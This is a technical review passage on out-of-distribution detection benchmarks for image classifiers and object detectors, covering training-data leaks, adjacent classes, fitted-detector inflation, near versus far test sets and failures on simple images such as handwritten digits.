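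### When the "novel" class was in the training data

A more basic mistake is to present a class as novel when the detector was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports this mistake in a test of detectors on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The test treated memos as novel because they resemble other document types, but memos were also among the classes used to train the model and fit the detectors.

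The main detector switches off random parts of the network 25 times and measures how the document's embedding changes. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance from these measurements. For comparison, Balachandran also trained a linear classifier on the same measurements with the correct "familiar" and "novel" labels, which a real detector would not have. This table shows the average AUROCs over five runs:

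| Memos | Main detector | Mahalanobis on embeddings | KNN | Classifier given the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Removed, then model retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

An AUROC of 0.326 means that the main detector usually scored memos as *more* familiar than the held-out documents from the other training classes. This result is reasonable because the detector had been fitted to memos. Balachandran's earlier audit reported the poor performance but did not identify this cause. The developers of the main detector's method had avoided the mistake by keeping their novel class, advertisements, out of training.

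The last column may offer a way to recognise such a leak without retraining the network. If the network has learned to separate memos from other documents, a classifier given the labels can easily pick them out, even if a detector scores them as familiar. A new class that is merely hard should be less cleanly separable. In a test on newsgroup posts, ordinary detectors had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.60 on one new class, and even the classifier given the labels reached only 0.882.

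Balachandran therefore suspects a leak when the classifier given the labels is nearly perfect but the best ordinary detector scores below 0.65. In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this rule flagged 18 of 20 tests with deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean tests. Many of these tests shared networks and data, so the 52 results are not all independent.

In a further test with four networks, the rule flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of training and test sets, the one with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel set. Balachandran considers this pair hard rather than leaky, so the rule can mistake a hard test for a leaky one. A pair that passes can still have the contamination found in Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit, because familiar objects in test pictures are a different fault from a test class in the training data.

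### Tests with adjacent classes

Close classes can defeat a detector even if every label is correct. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) explains how this happens when a network learns without class labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. If the pictures are of faces, the network can match the copies by hair or background and ignore the expression. A detector built on its features may then miss a new expression.

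In their proof, an image has two independent parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The training task depends only on *x*₁, and the class only on *x*₂. If the network keeps no more information than its task requires, its features *z* satisfy

*I*(*x*₂; *z*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The features then have the same distribution for familiar and novel classes, so any score based on them has an AUROC of 0.5. Training only on pictures of certain expressions doesn't help, because *x*₂ gives no information about *x*₁.

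Real features usually keep some information about the class. For these cases, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for guessing the class from the features:

*H*<sub>b</sub>(*e*) + *P*(*e*) log(*K* − 1) ≥ *H*(*y*) − *I*(*z*; *y*)

*P*(*e*) is the error rate, *H*<sub>b</sub>(*e*) its entropy, *K* the number of classes and *H*(*y*) the uncertainty about the class. With four equally common expressions and no mutual information, the minimum error rate is 75%, the same as random guessing. This minimum falls as the features carry more information about the class.

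Ordinary benchmarks can miss this weakness because they take novel images from another dataset. The "adjacent" test instead randomly divides the classes of one dataset into training and novel classes. Existing detectors that learn without labels often do well on common benchmarks but failed under the conditions in the proof. Zero-shot detectors, which use a broadly pretrained model without training on the familiar classes, failed similarly.

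A random division doesn't remove mislabelled pictures, but it shouldn't concentrate them in the novel classes. The theory also predicts failure even without label errors, but it doesn't cover classifiers trained with labels. NINCO is the better evidence that close classes are hard for those classifiers.

### Telling a hard class from a contaminated one

The most direct check is to look at the pictures the detector accepted and compare them with the classifier's answers. The benchmark is wrong if a "police dog" is really a German shepherd, whereas the classifier is wrong if it labels a fur seal "sea lion". Inspecting a random sample as well shows how common such benchmark errors are. If none of 50 random images shows a training class, the true share of images that do is probably below about 6%.

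The contamination formula can then show whether the familiar objects are numerous enough to explain a low score. Suppose a class has an AUROC of 0.55 and 20% of its images are contaminated. If the AUROC on those is 0.5, the clean images score

(0.55 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5625

This class is still hard after correction. Contamination alone would lower its score from 0.90 to 0.55 only if 87.5% of its images showed training classes.

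The same reasoning applies to severity level 10, where most of the 525 classifiers scored near 0.5 with MSP. If the clean images there scored 0.80, about 83% of the level would have to be contaminated to lower the result to 0.55, more than twice the 38.2% in the benchmark's overall sample. Level 10 may well be more contaminated than average, so only inspecting it could show how much of its difficulty is real.

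An AUROC well below 0.5 is also a reason to check the training data. The clearest test is to retrain without the suspect class. The score should recover, as it did for memos, if the class had leaked into training, and stay low if the class is hard to detect.

The distinction also depends on the training labels. In the dog-breed experiment by Long and colleagues, only the network trained on separate breeds could detect new ones. Under NINCO's rules, a new breed is novel for that network but familiar for the one that learned only "dog", so the second network would be correct not to flag it.

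## Very distant inputs and differences in appearance

Plots of detection performance against semantic distance suggest that novel images get easier to detect the further they lie from the training classes. But a detector may flag distant images because of their style or source. Some very simple images, such as handwritten digits, can get high confidence scores even though they look nothing like the training images.

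William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD, the hand-curated set of 637 classes, to separate the effect of content from that of appearance. They took its images from ImageNet-21K so that the classes would be new but the pictures would look much like ImageNet-1K's. They concluded that detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes, and that recent detectors bring little improvement in finding new classes. On the Incremental Shift benchmark, by contrast, content affected AUROC much more than style did, but few of that benchmark's photographs have a drastically different style.

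### Learning to recognise a test set

A detector can also do well on a test set because it has learned to recognise that set. Researchers often use some novel pictures to tune a detector, then test it on other pictures from the same collection. Doing well on this test shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual pictures. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the detector would work on a different collection.

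They tested 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures in two ways. In the usual test, they fitted a detector on half of a novel set, such as iNaturalist, and tested it on the other half. In the stricter test, they fitted the detector on the other novel sets and tested it on the same half of iNaturalist. They call the difference in AUROC between the two tests "inflation".

Their starting point is VarRatio, a score with nothing to tune. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distances *d*<sub>c</sub> from an image to each class *c*:

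VarRatio = log(min *d*<sub>c</sub>) − log(Var *d*<sub>c</sub>)

A high value suggests a novel image, because the pattern that Kim and Yoon found in training-class images, one small distance and many large ones, makes the score low. The table compares VarRatio with scores that Lee and Kang fitted on novel images:

| Score | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, stricter test | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, stricter test |
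|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear combination of 13 measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear combination of all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, fitting all the features seems to raise AUROC by 0.098, but only 0.025 of that gain remains on an unseen set. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse on an unseen set than VarRatio, which needs no fitting. The difference between the usual test and the stricter one is larger at a fixed threshold. When the ImageNet detector is set to accept 95% of training-class images, it misses 5% of the novel images in the usual test and 35% in the stricter one.

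Long and colleagues trained a probe on half of SSB-hard, and it reached an AUROC of 0.968 on the other half. Given the results above, that score may partly reflect features specific to SSB-hard.

Lee and Kang also tried the common practice of choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set, and found almost no inflation. The inflation comes from detectors that learn many weights from novel images.

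### What the fitted detectors learned

Two controls suggest what the fitted detectors had learned. In the first, Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector on sorted and unsorted lists of an image's distances to all the training classes. Sorting removes the information about which distance belongs to which class. For example, if one image has distances of 2, 5 and 9 to three classes and another has 9, 2 and 5, both sorted lists are 2, 5, 9, even though the images are close to different classes. Inflation was lower with sorted lists, at 0.031 versus 0.083 on ImageNet and 0.068 versus 0.168 on CIFAR-100.

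The second control compares the 13 measurements in the table, which also hide the identity of the nearby classes, with 13 random combinations of features, which can reveal it. Inflation was more than five times as high with the random combinations on ImageNet (0.109 against 0.019) and more than four times as high on CIFAR-100 (0.204 against 0.048). In both controls, inflation was higher on all 17 networks with the version that could reveal class identity.

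The fitted detectors therefore seem to learn which training classes a novel set lies close to. A detector fitted on plant pictures, for example, might learn to treat closeness to certain plant-like classes as a sign of novelty. This closeness depends at least as much on content as on photographic style, so the experiment doesn't show that detectors respond mainly to appearance.

Lee and Kang also derive a formula for the inflation of a linear detector. Let *Δ* be the vector from the average training image to the average image of one novel set, measured in units that account for the normal spread of the features. Let *θ* be the angle between *Δ* and the average displacement of the other novel sets. Then

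inflation = ‖*Δ*‖ × (1 − cos *θ*)

Here inflation is a difference in separation, measured in standard deviations. Separation *s* corresponds to an AUROC of *Φ*(*s*/√2), where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖*Δ*‖ is 2, the usual test gives an AUROC of about 0.92. The stricter test gives 0.90 if the cosine is 0.9 and 0.71 if it is 0.4.

The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation on ImageNet. The cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for those that reveal it. So different novel sets lie in quite different directions from the training data in the network's features, which a ranking by distance alone can't show.

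### Current scores on near and far sets

Lee and Kang also compared 11 detectors on OpenOOD's near and far groups. These are the average AUROCs for six of them. Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.750 |
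| Maximum logit | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Energy | 0.718 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.770 |
| KNN | 0.761 | 0.897 | 0.780 | 0.801 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 0.923 | 0.754 | 0.812 |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 0.938 | 0.765 | 0.828 |

On ImageNet, all 11 detectors do better on the far group, as expected from how OpenOOD chose the groups. CIFAR-100 is the fairer test, and there six of the 11 do better on the near group. MSP and ODIN also did better on the near group on the single network that Zhang and colleagues tested.

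VarRatio has the highest AUROC on the far group for CIFAR-100 but a lower AUROC than MSP on the near group. This fits the pattern Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found on similar networks, where scores based on logits did well on close sets and scores based on feature geometry did well on distant ones.

### From near to extreme with 56 training recipes

The far group for ImageNet still consists of ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues added two more groups to their study of 56 ResNet-50 models and 21 detectors. The extreme group again contains handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing, and the synthetic group contains artificial images that test for specific weaknesses, such as failing to notice a broken sensor.

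The near group was the hardest, but its AUROC varied less between models and detectors than in the extreme and synthetic groups, where the differences were wide. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the extreme group is always the easiest. Even if that group's average is high, a particular combination of network and detector could fail on handwritten digits.

Krumpl and colleagues found that the choice of group accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of model and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either alone. When they left out the near group, the combination's share rose to 33%. Choosing a detector that suits the model therefore matters more for distant images than for close ones, where most combinations perform poorly.

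The relation between accuracy and detection had a similar shape in all four groups. Up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), more accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, AUROCs barely declined as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08).

Many of the low-accuracy models had undergone adversarial training, which can weaken both classification and detection. The least accurate of them classified 54.6% of ImageNet images correctly and had an average AUROC of about 0.71.

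Above the baseline, the training method seems to matter more than accuracy:

| Training method | How it alters the training pictures | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Blends altered copies of one picture | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| MixUp | Blends two pictures and their labels | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels | 78.6% | 0.797 |

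AugMix and MixUp have the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.056. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the poor results of MixUp and CutMix to the way both methods squeeze the features into a smaller space and narrow the range of the maximum logit, which makes familiar and novel images overlap more.

The rise at low accuracy was steepest for scores such as MSP. Across the 56 models, MSP separated novel images from correctly classified training-class images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer images, which should raise MSP's overall AUROC even if the classifier is no better at recognising novelty.

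GRAM, which checks whether activations in many layers are correlated in the usual way, had an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases and the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors. SCALE, which rescales the last-layer activations, ranked first, but its performance depended more on how the network had been trained.

### Detectors that miss handwritten digits

The results in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* include several detectors that miss many handwritten digits. This table shows AUROCs for a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100:

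| Novel set | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.434 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.482 |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 0.968 | 0.820 | 0.476 |
| LSUN (scenes), resized | 0.816 | 0.943 | 0.917 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.801 | 0.923 | 0.912 |
| Textures | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.714 | 0.903 | 0.899 |

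Energy does best on the three sets where the Mahalanobis distance does worse than chance. On the other four, the Mahalanobis distance does much better than energy. Both detectors use the same network, so no single ranking of these sets by difficulty could fit both.

The two LSUN rows also show how much a picture's format can matter. Both sets contain scenes from the same collection, but one is cropped and the other is resized to fit the network. Energy's AUROC is 0.152 lower on the resized pictures than on the cropped ones, while the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC is 0.441 higher. Cropping removes part of a scene, so the content isn't identical, but both sets show the same general kind of subject.

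KNN's problem with digits is clearer from FPR95 than from AUROC. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, KNN had a higher AUROC on digits (0.879) than on house numbers (0.867), but its FPR95 was 83.5% on digits and 54.8% on house numbers.

This can happen when novel images all get similar scores. Suppose every digit scores higher than 10% of the training-class images and lower than the other 90%. The AUROC is then 0.9, but the FPR95 threshold rejects only the lowest-scoring 5% of training-class images, so the detector accepts every digit.

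### Why simple images can look familiar

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* attributes KNN's difficulty in detecting simple images to neural collapse, which concentrates most of the variation among training features in the directions that separate the classes. A simple image may resemble a training image in those directions but differ from it in the remaining ones, called the residual. KNN measures distance over all directions together, so a small but unusual difference in the residual has almost no effect on the distance.

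For example, suppose a novel image differs from its neighbour by 3 units in the main directions and 0.1 in the residual. The total distance is √(9 + 0.01), or about 3.002. If training images normally differ by 0.01 in the residual, the novel image's residual difference is ten times the usual amount, but it adds only about 0.002 to the distance.

The proposed remedy, D-KNN, measures nearest-neighbour distance separately in the two sets of directions. It standardises each distance by its usual spread among training images, then averages the two. On the WideResNet, this reduced the share of missed digits from 31.3% to 2.3%, which suggests that the residual contains useful information.

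But other results in the same tables don't fit the explanation well:

- **The Mahalanobis distance should benefit from the residual**, because it gives extra weight to directions with little variation. It is the detector that fails most badly on digits.
- **Stronger concentration doesn't always make KNN worse.** The main directions contain about 490 times as much variation as the residual for CIFAR-100 and 28 times as much for CIFAR-10. KNN nevertheless missed more handwritten letters with CIFAR-10 (30.9%) than with CIFAR-100 (23.0%).
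- **The remedy doesn't help every network.** On a DenseNet, another convolutional network, ordinary KNN missed only 1.6% of digits, and D-KNN missed 5.5%.

The evidence for failures on sensor noise is weaker still for KNN. D-KNN reached an AUROC of 0.949 on noisy CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 0.797 for MSP, but ordinary KNN already reached 0.934. The noisy pictures also show familiar classes, so this tests whether a detector can identify poor image quality, not new classes.

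The claim that these detectors are good at catching subtle changes in content needs a separate test, because none of the study's CIFAR test sets closely resembles the training classes. The ImageNet results offer some support, since KNN with a ResNet-50 missed 42.5% of NINCO, which OpenOOD labels near, but 62.6% of iNaturalist, which it labels far.

The layer from which a detector takes its features may also matter. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* describes an experiment that combined Mahalanobis distances from four depths of a ResNet, with weights fitted to one novel set at a time. The early layers got the most weight for some medical images, the middle layers for others, and the deeper layers for ImageNet. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which are both in ImageNet's near group. A detector that uses only the last layer could therefore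 miss a difference that is clear in an earlier layer.

### Finding an unknown object and naming it correctly

Semantic distance has two opposite effects in object detection. An object-detection model draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names each one. It can fail on an unknown object by giving it a familiar name or by not drawing a box around it.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, tested both failures at three distances. The near and far sets are for models trained on the 20 classes of Pascal-VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The near set contains objects similar to a training class, such as foxes, which resemble dogs, and zebras, which resemble horses. The far set contains other unknown objects. The "farther" set is for models trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes.

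They first removed pictures containing training classes, because an older benchmark had included many unlabelled people and dining tables. They then checked the sets by hand and used CLIP to compare how similar each set was to the training pictures.

The models found near objects more easily than far and farther ones, but were also more likely to mistake near objects for known objects. This makes sense if a model has learned what its training objects generally look like. It may draw a box around a zebra because the zebra looks like a horse, and label it "horse" for the same reason.

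The older benchmark used AUROC and FPR95, which are calculated only from the boxes that a model draws. One model trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the pictures in one test set, so those pictures didn't affect the result. Montoya and colleagues therefore added measures that count every labelled unknown object, including the share that the model finds and flags as unknown (unknown recall) and the share that it mistakes for a known class.

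This example uses invented numbers for 100 unknown objects at each distance:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Found and flagged as unknown | 40 | 20 |
| Found but given a familiar name | 40 | 10 |
| Not found | 20 | 70 |

The model correctly flags two thirds of the far objects it finds and half of the near ones. But it finds fewer far objects, so overall it flags only 20 of the 100 far objects, compared with 40 of the near ones. Whether distance makes the task easier depends on whether missing an object is worse than misnaming it. For a car, ignoring an unfamiliar object on the road could be just as dangerous as giving it the wrong name.

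The farther set comes with a different training set, so differences between it and the other two could come from the training classes or the driving scenes as well as from distance.

### Distance and direction

The formula from Lee and Kang helps explain why a more distant set can be harder to detect. For a fixed linear score, the separation between a novel set and the training data is

separation = ‖*Δ*‖ × cos *φ*

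Here *φ* is the angle between the set's displacement *Δ* and the direction in which the score increases. Suppose one novel set is at a distance of 1.5 with cos *φ* = 0.8, and another is at a distance of 4 with cos *φ* = 0.1. Their separations are 1.2 and 0.4, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.61. The second set is harder to detect even though it is much further away. If cos *φ* were negative, the AUROC would be below 0.5.

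Most detectors aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But it shows why a curve of difficulty against semantic distance depends on which images are at each distance. In the WideResNet example, the Mahalanobis distance could perform very well on the most distant group if that group contained mostly photographs. If handwritten digits replaced the photographs, its curve could drop below chance there, while energy's curve could rise almost to 1.

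Separate curves for photographs, drawings and simple images would show such differences, as would the spread among test sets at each distance. Object detection also needs separate curves for the objects a model misses and those it names wrongly, since one kind of error can fall with distance while the other rises.
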